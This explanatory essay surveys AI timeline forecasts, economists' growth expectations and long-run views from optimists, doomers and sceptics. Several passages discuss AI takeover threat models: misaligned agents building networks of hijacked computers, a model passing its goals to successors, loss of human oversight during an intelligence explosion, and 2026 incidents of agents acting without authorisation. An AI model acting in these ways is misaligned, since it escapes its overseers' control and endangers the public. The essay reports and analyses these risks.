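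Slow adoption would not rule out a new technological regime. If AI eventually raised output tenfold but took 40 years to spread, growth would average about 6% a year. That is far below the 30% threshold for explosive growth, but about twice the world's present rate. Roots of Progress expects AI to take decades to spread, but thinks it could begin an "intelligence age" and that sustained double-digit growth is not a crazy idea.

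## What forecasters predict for the next ten years

Forecasts for the next ten years range from superintelligence in 2027 to American economic growth only slightly faster than today's. They are hard to compare because forecasters give dates for different events and attach different conditions to them.

### The AI 2027 scenario

The best-known forecast of very fast change is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month story of how AI could go from unreliable assistants in 2025 to superintelligence at the end of 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, used to work at OpenAI and now runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

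The story follows an imaginary American company that builds AI to do AI research. By early 2026, the company's algorithms improve 1.5 times as fast as they would without AI. In March 2027 a new model writes software better than the best engineers, and the algorithms improve four times as fast. By September 2027 another model is better than any person at AI research, and the company makes about a year's algorithmic progress every week. China has stolen one of the models, so the company fears losing its lead if it stops to deal with signs that its AI can't be trusted. The story has two endings, one in which the company races on and one in which it slows down.

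When *AI 2027* came out, its authors considered 2027 the most likely single year for AGI. Their median dates were somewhat later because they also gave some weight to AI taking much longer. They did not expect every detail of the scenario to come true. In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland recalls giving perhaps a 10–20% chance to the scenario's account of the goals its AI ends up with. It is therefore fairer to judge the scenario by how well it predicts the pace of events than by whether its plot comes true.

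*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found in February that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. With more data, Lifland and Kokotajlo raised this to about 75% in July. In the AI 2027 scenario, the stretch from fully automated coding to superintelligence takes up 2027. At 65% of the predicted pace, it would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, and at 75%, from about August 2027 to late 2028. Before counting any help from AI, they expected the real dates to be later because computing power and staff would grow more slowly.

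The results behind the average varied widely. In the February grading, AI companies' revenue had reached 80% of the predicted level, but AI's speed-up of research had reached only 17%. Everything in the scenario after early 2027 depends on that speed-up, so the scenario looked far too fast on the measure that mattered most.

The AI Futures Project's dates have moved in both directions. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines an "automated coder" as AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Kokotajlo's median date for this moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the first three months of 2026. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead moved their dates slightly earlier again in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

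They also changed their method in August. Their earlier forecasts relied on METR's time horizon, but nobody knows how long a horizon an automated coder would need. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up software engineers. Suppose AI makes engineers 1.5 times as fast, a gain of 0.5, and the gain doubles every six months. Engineers would then be twice as fast after six months and nine times as fast after two years. The speed-up is more closely related to what they want to forecast than the time horizon is, but they still have to guess how large a speed-up counts as an automated coder. The method also depends on measurements of the present speed-up, which come largely from engineers' own estimates.

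### Forecasts after METR's report

METR's finding that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled, mostly because of AI, changed many forecasts within days. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. By that measure, the real world was about five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, after being far behind it nine months earlier.

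All of these forecasters now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development much. They roughly mean AI that a company would rather use alone than employ a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, who expects the fastest progress of the group, gave even odds of such AI arriving by the end of 2028. The forecasters also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

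The table shows their main calculations.

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in staff's reported productivity gains | mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much R&D its AI does | late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research speed-up per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
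| Keep only the runs of their full model that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The methods give similar dates, but they are not independent. Most rely on data from Anthropic, and a mistake in METR's estimate would affect several of them. If the overall speed-up were 1.3, the low end of METR's range, AI's part would be about 1.24 instead of 1.7.

Another reason to doubt the February date is that in August, even the most aggressive version of the full model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress this much by November. To get the new date, Lifland and his colleagues kept only the few simulated histories that matched METR's estimate. That is reasonable if the model is sound and the world has turned out to be one of its fastest cases. But such a large surprise is also a reason to suspect the model, and they could not determine what had gone wrong with it. The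 dates became later when they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, because that implies slower growth since then. They published quickly and warned of possible errors, though they doubted that any would change the main conclusion.

Other people who follow AI closely were more cautious. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if there were no slowdown and still nothing close to one by the end of 2028. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that people who fear an AI takeover used to expect the danger in perhaps a decade and now expect it within a few years. It adds that they are a small circle, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the same number of separate judgements. One sceptic of an intelligence explosion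 wrote that METR's redacted report "is missing too much" to be convincing.

Naam argues that the gap between benchmarks and real work is growing. If he is right, extending benchmark trends into 2027 will give dates that are too early. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that time horizons on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies are two or three times shorter than on METR's tasks, but it sees no rapid growth in that gap.

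### How the definition changes the date

Most forecasts of AGI are later than these. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel of AI experts about AGI, which it defined as AI that is better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. If AGI does arrive by then, the experts' median date is 2050. Superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, gave 2047. The experts' two answers together imply only about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5).

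AI Impacts ran the largest survey of AI researchers in late 2023, with 2,778 participants. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) notes that the median date for AI that outperforms people at all tasks was 2047. This was 13 years earlier than in a survey a year before. Other participants, asked about automating every occupation, gave a median of 2116. Machines that can do every task can do every occupation, so most of the 69-year difference probably comes from how people react to the wording. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) attributes the later date to the time needed for economic deployment, but both groups were told to consider whether automation was feasible, not whether anybody would adopt it.

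In late July 2026, the median forecasts on the forecasting website Metaculus for the arrival of "weakly general" AI and general AI were August 2028 and October 2032, respectively. To count as general, a system must also be able to assemble a complicated model car, so part of the four-year gap is the time forecasters expect robotics to take.

OpenAI has set a target of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher, without giving a probability. Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* restated that prediction in checkable terms and, before METR's report, gave it about a 6% chance.

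| Forecaster | Event | Date | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | AI better than a team of the best AI researchers | probably 2027 | no large deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 | no large deliberate slowdown |
| OpenAI | Automated AI researcher | March 2028 | company target |
| Metaculus | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 | none |
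| Metaculus | General AI, including some robotics | October 2032 | none |
| AI Impacts survey | AI better and cheaper at every task | 2047 | science continues without major disruption |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel | AI better than most professionals at all non-physical occupations | 2050 | AGI arrives before 2100 |
| AI Impacts survey | Every occupation automatable | 2116 | science continues without major disruption |

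When the same kind of people answer different questions, definitions explain much of the difference in their forecasts. But Lifland's group and the Forecasting Research Institute's panel disagree mainly about how fast AI will improve. Their dates are about two decades apart, even though automating all white-collar work and outperforming most professionals in every non-physical occupation are similar achievements. Some of the gap may be because the panel answered before METR's report.

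### Strong AI and ordinary growth

Karger and his colleagues tried to separate expectations about AI from expectations about the economy. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 52 experts from AI companies and policy institutes, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Participants spent an average of eight hours on the survey. They gave probabilities for three levels of AI capability in 2030 and forecast American economic growth under each. A capability counted only if AI could do the work as cheaply and reliably as people.

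| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | AI does half of one-day freelance jobs | AI does almost all five-day freelance jobs | AI surpasses all freelance programmers |
| Science | Good literature reviews | Automated laboratories make rapid advances in solar cells | Years of research take months or days |
| Robots | Unload dishwashers in some homes | Do dishes as fast as people | Help in any home or factory |
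| Probability, economists | 39% | 47% | 14% |
| Probability, superforecasters | 45% | 42% | 13% |
| Probability, public | 41% | 41% | 18% |
| Annual growth 2025–2029, economists | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% |

AI experts gave moderate and rapid progress a combined 62% chance, and economists gave them 61%. In programming, AI had probably passed the slow scenario by autumn 2026, at least on well-specified tasks, since the best models could complete about half of METR's week-long tasks. Robots were much further from the abilities the scenarios describe.

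The next table shows each group's median growth forecasts, first with everything considered and then assuming rapid progress. American growth averaged about 2.4% over the five years before the survey.

| Group | 2025–2029 | 2025–2029, rapid AI | 2045–2049 | 2045–2049, rapid AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
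| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

No group's median growth forecast is close to 30%, even if AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. The economists' forecast for rapid progress is also below the 4–5% that Moll and Imas consider a reasonable baseline. Still, the extra percentage point of growth from rapid progress would make the American economy 25% larger by 2050 than the economists otherwise expect.

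In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the economists most often explained their forecasts by pointing out that earlier general-purpose technologies took decades to raise productivity. Many also mentioned ageing populations, trade wars and the years it takes to build power plants and data centres. The 20% of respondents who expected the most growth by 2030 tended to emphasise scientific breakthroughs instead, and some of them doubted that GDP would still be a meaningful measure.

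Slow adoption is a good reason to expect little extra growth by 2030, but a weaker one for the late 2040s, more than 15 years after the capabilities in the rapid scenario would exist. By then, the economists expect people to use generative AI in 62% of working hours. They also expect labour productivity to grow by 4% a year, about twice as fast as now. But they expect the share of adults in the labour force to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050 under rapid progress, which would take about half a percentage point a year off growth. If AI and robots could do most of the work those people had done, losing those workers would reduce output much less. A forecast of 3.5% growth therefore makes sense only if important work still depends on people.

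### What the economists disagree about

The economist Tom Cunningham concluded in 2025 that people who disagree about AI's economic effects mainly disagree about how fast AI will improve. Karger and colleagues tested this by dividing the variation in economists' growth forecasts for 2025–2029 into four parts.

| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about growth at a given level of AI | 78.7% |
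| Disagreement between economists about growth at a given level of AI | 16.1% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about which level AI will reach | 4.9% |
| Disagreement between economists about which level AI will reach | 0.3% |

Leaving out individual uncertainty, about 98% (16.1 / 16.4) of the economists' disagreement is about how AI of a given ability would affect growth. A quarter of them gave the rapid scenario a probability of 6.7% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. Since they think rapid progress would add only about one percentage point to growth, that 13-point gap changes expected growth by only 0.13 points. Their forecasts of growth under rapid progress vary much more, with the middle half ranging from 2.9% to 4.5%.

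But for someone who expects explosive growth of 30% in the rapid scenario, the same 13-point gap changes expected growth by nearly four percentage points. The decomposition therefore explains why economists disagree with one another, but it doesn't refute Cunningham's view that, in the wider dispute, AI insiders expect both faster progress and larger effects.

The survey may also understate disagreement about AI. The rapid scenario has no upper limit, so it covers both AI that barely meets the description and AI that far exceeds it. Two economists who gave different growth rates may have been imagining AI with very different capabilities. Karger and colleagues think the problem is limited, because participants' written explanations showed a broadly similar understanding of the scenarios.

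The researchers contacted 4,866 experts, but only 147 completed the survey. The final sample included only two economists from the famous group. The survey also displayed historical growth figures prominently, which may have pulled forecasts towards those figures. However, a separate panel in February 2026 thought rapid AI progress more likely but gave very similar economic forecasts. News about AI's abilities alone may therefore do little to change economists' minds about growth.

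### How good earlier forecasts were

Forecasts of AI's performance on difficult tests have often been too low. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters put the chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3%, and AI specialists put it at 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. The institute has since said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

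Specialists who expected fast progress have also underestimated it. An author at Redwood Research expected AI's time horizon to be about four times as long on programming tasks that are easy to check as on METR's tasks. It turned out to be about 20 times as long, and he thinks more than 100 times is plausible.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* finds that expert estimates of when AI will reach human level have shifted over five years from the middle of the century towards the near term. When estimates keep moving in the same direction, forecasters have probably been reacting too slowly to the evidence. That is a reason to think 2050 is too late a date for AGI as the Forecasting Research Institute defines it, though it doesn't show that 2027 is right.

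The AI Futures Project has a mixed record. The numerical predictions in *AI 2027* were too fast overall in its first year. At the end of 2025, when progress at Anthropic had already begun to speed up according to METR's figures, Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder was still late 2029. Three months later he brought it forward to mid-2028. Revising a forecast when the evidence changes is sensible, but swings of a year or more within a few months mean each new date is very uncertain. The November forecast can be checked at the end of 2027. All of its authors thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably exist by then if nobody slowed development much.

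The economists' forecasts will take longer to check because the first ones cover growth up to the end of 2029. Failed predictions about mathematics contests are weak evidence against these forecasts, since a model can win a medal without changing how a hospital or a building site works. Both groups could also be right. If a superhuman AI researcher arrived in late 2027, American growth could still average 2.5% for the five years to 2029, because less than half of that period would remain.

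## What optimists and doomers expect in the long run

Forecasts for the next few years don't establish where fast AI progress would eventually lead. Optimists, doomers and sceptics each argue in several steps, only some of which require AI to improve quickly.

### Kurzweil's merger of people and machines

The inventor Ray Kurzweil made one of the best-known optimistic forecasts in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He predicted that AI would match human intelligence by 2029, and that by 2045 the machine intelligence created each year would be a billion times as powerful as all human intelligence in 2005. He kept both dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024).

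Kurzweil starts from what he calls the law of accelerating returns. Each generation of information technology helps engineers build the next, so computing keeps getting exponentially cheaper. He expects this to make human-level AI possible, and AI to then simulate biology well enough to replace many slow experiments. He predicts that in the 2030s, microscopic robots will begin to repair the body and connect the brain to computers, and that by 2045, people who have merged with machines will be about a million times as intelligent as before.

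He expects careful people to reach "longevity escape velocity" in the early 2030s, when medicine will add at least one year to their remaining life expectancy every year. If a woman has a remaining life expectancy of 20 years and medicine adds a quarter of a year annually, roughly how fast life expectancy at birth has risen in the longest-lived countries, she can expect to live about 27 more years (20 / 0.75). If medicine adds a full year annually, her remaining life expectancy stays at 20 years.

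Steady doubling is enough for all of this, without an intelligence explosion. The 2029 date looks much less far-fetched than it did in 2005, but the medical steps are far less certain. Researchers need years to find out whether a treatment slows ageing, and an AI's success at predicting text or proving theorems is little evidence that tiny robots can work safely inside a brain. Genewein and colleagues caution that even an AI far beyond human level might not be able to cure ageing, build such robots or upload a mind.

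### Amodei's compressed century

Amodei described a nearer, less exotic future in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He imagined "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", made up of millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields. He expected them to make 50 to 100 years of biological progress in five to ten years.

Amodei argued that much of biology's progress comes from a small number of discoveries, such as the gene-editing tool CRISPR, and that a few very capable people often make several of them. That suggests talent is scarce, and AI could supply more of it. He settled on a tenfold speed-up instead of a hundredfold one because cells take time to grow and experiments have to be done in sequence.

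By the end of that period, he thought, medicine could prevent or treat nearly all infectious diseases, eliminate most cancers and perhaps double the human lifespan to 150 years. For poor countries, his best case was economic growth of about 20% a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse hope for similar gains in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, including enough material abundance for everyone to live in a way today's billionaires would envy.

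In September 2026, Amodei still believed that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. The early end of that range is hard to reconcile with how long drug trials take. In 2024, he argued that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, and that trials can quickly show when a drug is very effective, as they did with the Covid vaccines. This is plausible for infections and some cancers, but less convincing for dementia, where patients decline over many years.

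In the same essay, he wrote that he wanted companies to slow down because AI was starting to help build its successors and attempts to prevent harm were falling behind. He feared that within six to 12 months, misaligned agents (ones pursuing goals their developers didn't intend) could build lasting networks of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes his view that "even an extra year or two", if companies used it well, could greatly reduce the danger.

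Amodei remains an optimist. In the second part of the essay, he argues that the risk of disaster isn't fixed, because it depends on how developers build AI and how societies govern it. On this view, a short delay does little harm, provided that companies can mostly solve safety in a few years.

### Why Yudkowsky and Soares expect extinction

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, don't think companies are close to solving the alignment problem. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone on Earth.

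People who hold such views often dislike the word "doomer". In a January 2026 essay, Amodei used "doomerism" partly to mean thinking about AI risk in a quasi-religious way. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Mowshowitz calls that description false and unhelpful. Yudkowsky and Soares do give an argument with five main premises.

| Premise | Does it need fast progress? |
|---|---|
| Developers will be able to build superintelligence | No, progress only has to continue |
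| They won't be able to choose its goals | No, though haste makes it harder to learn how |
| Its goals will leave no place for people | No |
| It will win any conflict with people | Partly, since slow progress gives defenders time to prepare |
| Nobody will get a second try | Partly, since slow progress gives more warnings |

To support the first premise, they argue that brains are physical objects that evolution produced without foresight, so there is no reason to think human intelligence is the limit. Computers are also far faster than neurons, and developers can copy software.

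The second premise comes from how developers make AI. Training adjusts billions of numbers until a model behaves well, but nobody understands what most of those numbers do. Yudkowsky and Soares say developers grow AI rather than design it. They compare training with evolution, which gave people a taste for sweet food because sugar supplied energy. People later invented sweeteners that satisfy the taste but supply no energy. Similarly, an AI trained to be helpful might end up wanting something that coincided with helpfulness during training but later diverges from it.

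Doomers also cite several incidents in 2026 in which AI agents acted without authorisation. These incidents are evidence that developers have imperfect control over their systems, though they don't show how fast AI is improving.

Many critics reject this premise. They point out that developers can test a model, examine its internal workings and train it again, whereas natural selection involved no check on whether people understood what they were being selected for. Today's models also follow instructions much better than those of a few years ago. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that good behaviour in tests can't show what a much more capable AI would do when nobody could stop it. No such AI exists, so the evidence so far doesn't settle the disagreement.

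The third premise could hold even if an AI did not hate people, because almost any large goal is easier to reach with more energy and raw materials, and people use both. Earth intercepts only about one two-billionth of the Sun's energy, so an AI that could use the rest would lose very little by leaving people alone, but it would still need some reason to accept that loss. The premise therefore fails if training gives AI a modest but genuine concern for people, which seems more achievable than giving it perfect goals.

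On the fourth premise, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that we can predict that a superintelligence would win without knowing how, just as a beginner can predict that a chess program will win without knowing its moves. The comparison assumes that people would have much weaker tools than the AI. If capabilities rose gradually, governments might have AI systems almost as capable and could use them for defence, as long as those systems were trustworthy.

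The fifth premise is that people would not survive an AI takeover, so engineers could not learn from the failure as they normally do. Developers can test their methods only on AI that is too weak to take over, and those methods may stop working once AI is strong enough to do so. The speed of progress matters most for this premise because it determines how much warning developers get. Ten models between today's AI and a superintelligence would give them ten chances to see a method begin to fail, while a single big jump would give them none. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, long expected gradual progress and thought that people could make AI safe. According to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026), he now sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

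Someone can accept most of the argument and still arrive at much lower odds: giving each of the five premises an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, yields about 33% (0.8^5). Yudkowsky and Soares are close to certain because they consider every step very likely. They don't claim to know when superintelligence will arrive, and their conclusion would be the same if it took 50 years, unless people used the time to find a different way of building it. They want a worldwide halt.

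### Losing influence without a takeover

People could also lose control without any AI seizing it. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need human participation. Firms need workers and customers. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and a ruler who loses all three falls from power.

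AI weakens that dependence gradually. Firms replace workers because their competitors do, and governments let AI run services because it is cheaper. If labour's share of income fell from 60% to 5%, a government that taxed all income at the same rate would get only 5% of its revenue from wages. It would then have less reason to keep workers healthy, educated or content. Some oil-rich states are a partial precedent, since they can fund themselves from oil revenue and are often less responsive to what their citizens want.

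These changes can reinforce one another. Companies with few human employees can lobby for laws that suit them, and AI that writes most of the news and entertainment can make those laws seem natural. Kulveit and colleagues think people could permanently lose their influence as a result, and possibly the resources they need to live.

The main objection is that people would still own the companies and could still vote. People who owned the machines could live well on the income, as shareholders do now. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that those rights would last, because they are enforced by courts, police and armies, where AI might by then do most of the work. That risk seems real over many decades, but it depends on AI replacing people almost everywhere. If the sceptics are right that important work will always need people, people would keep much of their bargaining power.

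This route requires neither an explosion nor an AI with hostile goals. Slow progress would give people more time to notice the loss and pass laws against it, but could also make it harder to notice, because no single year would look like an emergency.

### How an explosion could outrun safeguards

In September 2026, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) described the dangers of a much faster route, in which AI could compress years of its own progress into months or less. More than 20 researchers wrote it, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose work helped make modern AI possible; OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki; and Anthropic's Jack Clark. They wrote in a personal capacity, according to *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026).

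Their estimate of the AI workforce begins with OpenAI's computing power, which can produce about 10 trillion tokens a day. In one set of AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens on a job that might take a person a day. Dividing the first number by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, with a range from 2 million to 200 million. The calculation assumes that an expert-level AI would need no more computing power to run than today's models.

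Chan and colleagues then use the standard research equation, with *λ* (1.40) and *β* (1.01) averaged across three fields of AI research. Once AI does all the research, each doubling of software quality takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months, and progress is then more than ten times as fast as at the start.

This calculation describes what could happen without obstacles such as shortages of computing power and data. The underlying estimates are also very uncertain. In two of the three fields, the plausible range for the return to research extends well below one, the level under which progress would slow down. Chan and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and sometimes mixed.

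If an explosion did happen, they see three main dangers. One is that threats could develop faster than defences where the defence depends on physical work. AI might speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while somebody has to manufacture a vaccine and give it to people one at a time. Defenders have a better chance of keeping up in cybersecurity, where attack and defence are both mostly digital.

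People could also lose oversight of AI research. As they do less of the research themselves, they have fewer chances to catch mistakes and gradually lose the expertise to recognise them. A misaligned model that helped train its successor could pass on its own goals.

The third danger is concentrated power. Suppose one country's AI is six months ahead of another's. That is a modest lead now, but if progress became ten times as fast and the rival stayed six months behind, the gap would equal five years of progress at today's pace. A government could use such a lead to break into a rival's computer networks, and the rival might attack first to prevent it. Within a country, a political leader could automate jobs in the army and civil service and no longer need the cooperation of people who might refuse an order.

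Chan and colleagues admit that these effects are uncertain. AI might surpass people at mathematics and hacking long before it surpasses them in general, which would give society more time. Rivals might also copy new methods so quickly that no one gains a decisive lead. Samuel Hammond, a co-author, struggles to imagine sustained economic growth of 30% a year. His doubt is compatible with the paper, because AI could become dangerous long before it transformed factories and hospitals.

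### Ordinary change, a plateau and modest growth

Many sceptics expect AI to change a great deal without ending the present technological regime. In Narayanan and Kapoor's normal-technology view, AI spreads over decades, as electricity did, and people stay in charge of it. A similar disagreement came up at a July 2025 expert workshop held by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Some observers see AI's role in AI research as a step towards full automation, while others see it as an unremarkable extension of existing software tools.

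Progress could also plateau. Genewein and colleagues think that present methods might reach their limits by the end of the decade, and that human-level AI might take longer than a few years. Spending on computing power could stop rising, or developers could run short of new text from the internet, which Chan and colleagues expect after 2028. Models can practise mathematics and programming without new text, so a plateau might not affect every skill. In late 2026, the best models were still improving quickly, with no sign of a general plateau.

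A plateau need not be permanent. For long periods, few researchers took neural networks seriously, and progress resumed when more data and computing power became available. But even a 20-year plateau would make Kurzweil's predicted dates too early and give people much longer to work on safety.

Growth could also rise modestly and stay at the higher rate. The table shows how large an economy would become after 50 years at the rates some economists consider plausible.

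| Growth a year | Basis | Economy after 50 years (now = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | Surveyed economists' median for the late 2040s | 3.4 |
| 3.5% | The same economists, if AI progress is rapid | 5.6 |
| 4.5% | Middle of Moll and Imas's baseline | 9.0 |

After 50 years, an economy growing at 4.5% a year would be more than two and a half times as large as one that started at the same size and grew at 2.5%. The difference in living standards would be huge, though 4.5% growth is far from explosive. If AI only offset the effect of falling birth rates, growth figures would hardly change, and people could easily conclude, wrongly, that AI had no effect.

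Slow adoption is enough to keep growth ordinary for five or ten years, but it is a much weaker reason to expect ordinary growth over a century, since even electricity took only about 40 years to transform American factories. For the sceptics to be right over the long run, at least one obstacle has to last, such as physical work that robots can't do well or research that keeps getting harder.

### What a year is worth

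Fast progress brings cures and wealth sooner, but it shortens the time to correct mistakes. Both effects can involve enormous numbers of lives.

More than 60 million people die each year, mostly from disease. If advanced AI would prevent 40 million of those deaths, delaying it by a year would mean 40 million more deaths, about 0.5% of the world's population. Among people alive today, the delay would save more lives than it lost if it reduced the chance of human extinction by more than half a percentage point.

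At that threshold, someone with Amodei's worries could favour a delay of a year or two, while someone who puts the total risk at 0.1% should want none. The calculation leaves out future generations, and including them would make delay much more attractive. It also counts each death as prevented for good. If cured patients lived only another ten years, a year's delay would take away far fewer years of life than one would expect from the number of deaths.

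Each further year of delay needs its own reduction in risk to justify it. If the first year of extra safety research cut the chance of extinction by 3 percentage points, and each later year cut it by half as much as the year before, the first three years would pass this test, with cuts of 3, 1.5 and 0.75 points. The fourth year, with a cut of 0.375 points, would not.

### Would slower progress be safer?

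Slower progress would make AI safer only if something useful happened in the extra time. Toby Ord notes in his study for Forethought that an explosion may speed up AI capabilities relative to safety research, deliberation within companies and society's ability to respond. If AI made both capabilities and safety research advance ten times faster, safety research could keep up, but legislation would not, because a law that takes two years to pass would arrive after 20 years' worth of AI progress at the old pace. Amodei likewise argues in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI moves far faster than political institutions can.

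Safety researchers learn more from capable models than from primitive ones, so a year's delay just before AI becomes dangerous would probably help more than a year's delay in 2016 would have. That favours Amodei's plan over an earlier halt, but the plan requires developers to know roughly where the danger begins. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) compares them to drivers in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, where driving a little more slowly isn't enough. He is especially scornful of Anthropic's promise to wait 14 days before using a new model for research on its successors. If reaching a dangerous level took six more generations of models, those waits would add up to only 12 weeks.

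A pause can also lead to a sudden jump later. If companies stopped training frontier models for two years while the world's stock of AI chips kept tripling every year, they would have nine times as many chips when they resumed. They could then skip the intermediate models that would have given them warnings. Limiting chip production during the pause, or requiring companies to increase training compute gradually afterwards, would avoid much of this problem.

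Competition with rivals is the hardest obstacle to slowing AI development. Amodei opposes a complete halt partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build advanced AI first. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, agrees that China matters but thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China, so it would probably need an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to buy time and show China that America was serious. If negotiations failed, he would resume as slowly as America could without losing to China.

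Optimists and doomers disagree mostly about how hard it is to make AI safe. A country with a lead of one or two years can slow down alone if that much extra time is enough. If safety takes ten years, slowing down uses up the lead and leaves most of the work unfinished. Slower progress at the frontier would probably be safer overall, but one company or country slowing down alone could have little benefit.

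Measures to slow AI development can also be dangerous. Chan and colleagues warn that a government could use badly designed rules to hold back every company except one it favoured. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, GovAI's summary of their paper, still recommends that governments develop measures including a limit on how fast capabilities grow.

### Could an explosion only be delayed?

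Some people think that a slowdown can only postpone an intelligence explosion. Many companies and several governments want advanced AI, and the cost of building it keeps falling. If chips and algorithms keep improving at their present rates, a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost about $540,000 in five years. Inspectors can watch a few huge data centres much more easily than they could watch every organisation able to afford that.

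However, the cost is falling because of research and investment, so an agreement that limited AI research and chip production would slow the decline. Countries have also restrained technologies before. Dozens ban human reproductive cloning, and nobody has confirmed a case of it. But AI could bring far more profit and military power than cloning a person, so it would be much harder to restrain.

The claim also assumes, perhaps wrongly, that an explosion will be possible whenever people allow it. Chan and colleagues point out that the return to software research must eventually fall below one, because algorithms can't improve beyond physical limits. Suppose it stays above one for only ten more doublings of efficiency. Human-led research that made algorithms three times as efficient each year would use up those doublings in a little over six years. If a rule kept AI from doing research for seven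 years while people continued theirs, no explosion driven by software alone would follow when the rule ended.

Software would still be about a thousand times as efficient by then, but it would have improved at a steady pace, with time to test each new model. That would remove much of the danger Chan and colleagues describe, but not the danger Yudkowsky and Soares describe, which comes from how capable AI becomes, however gradually.
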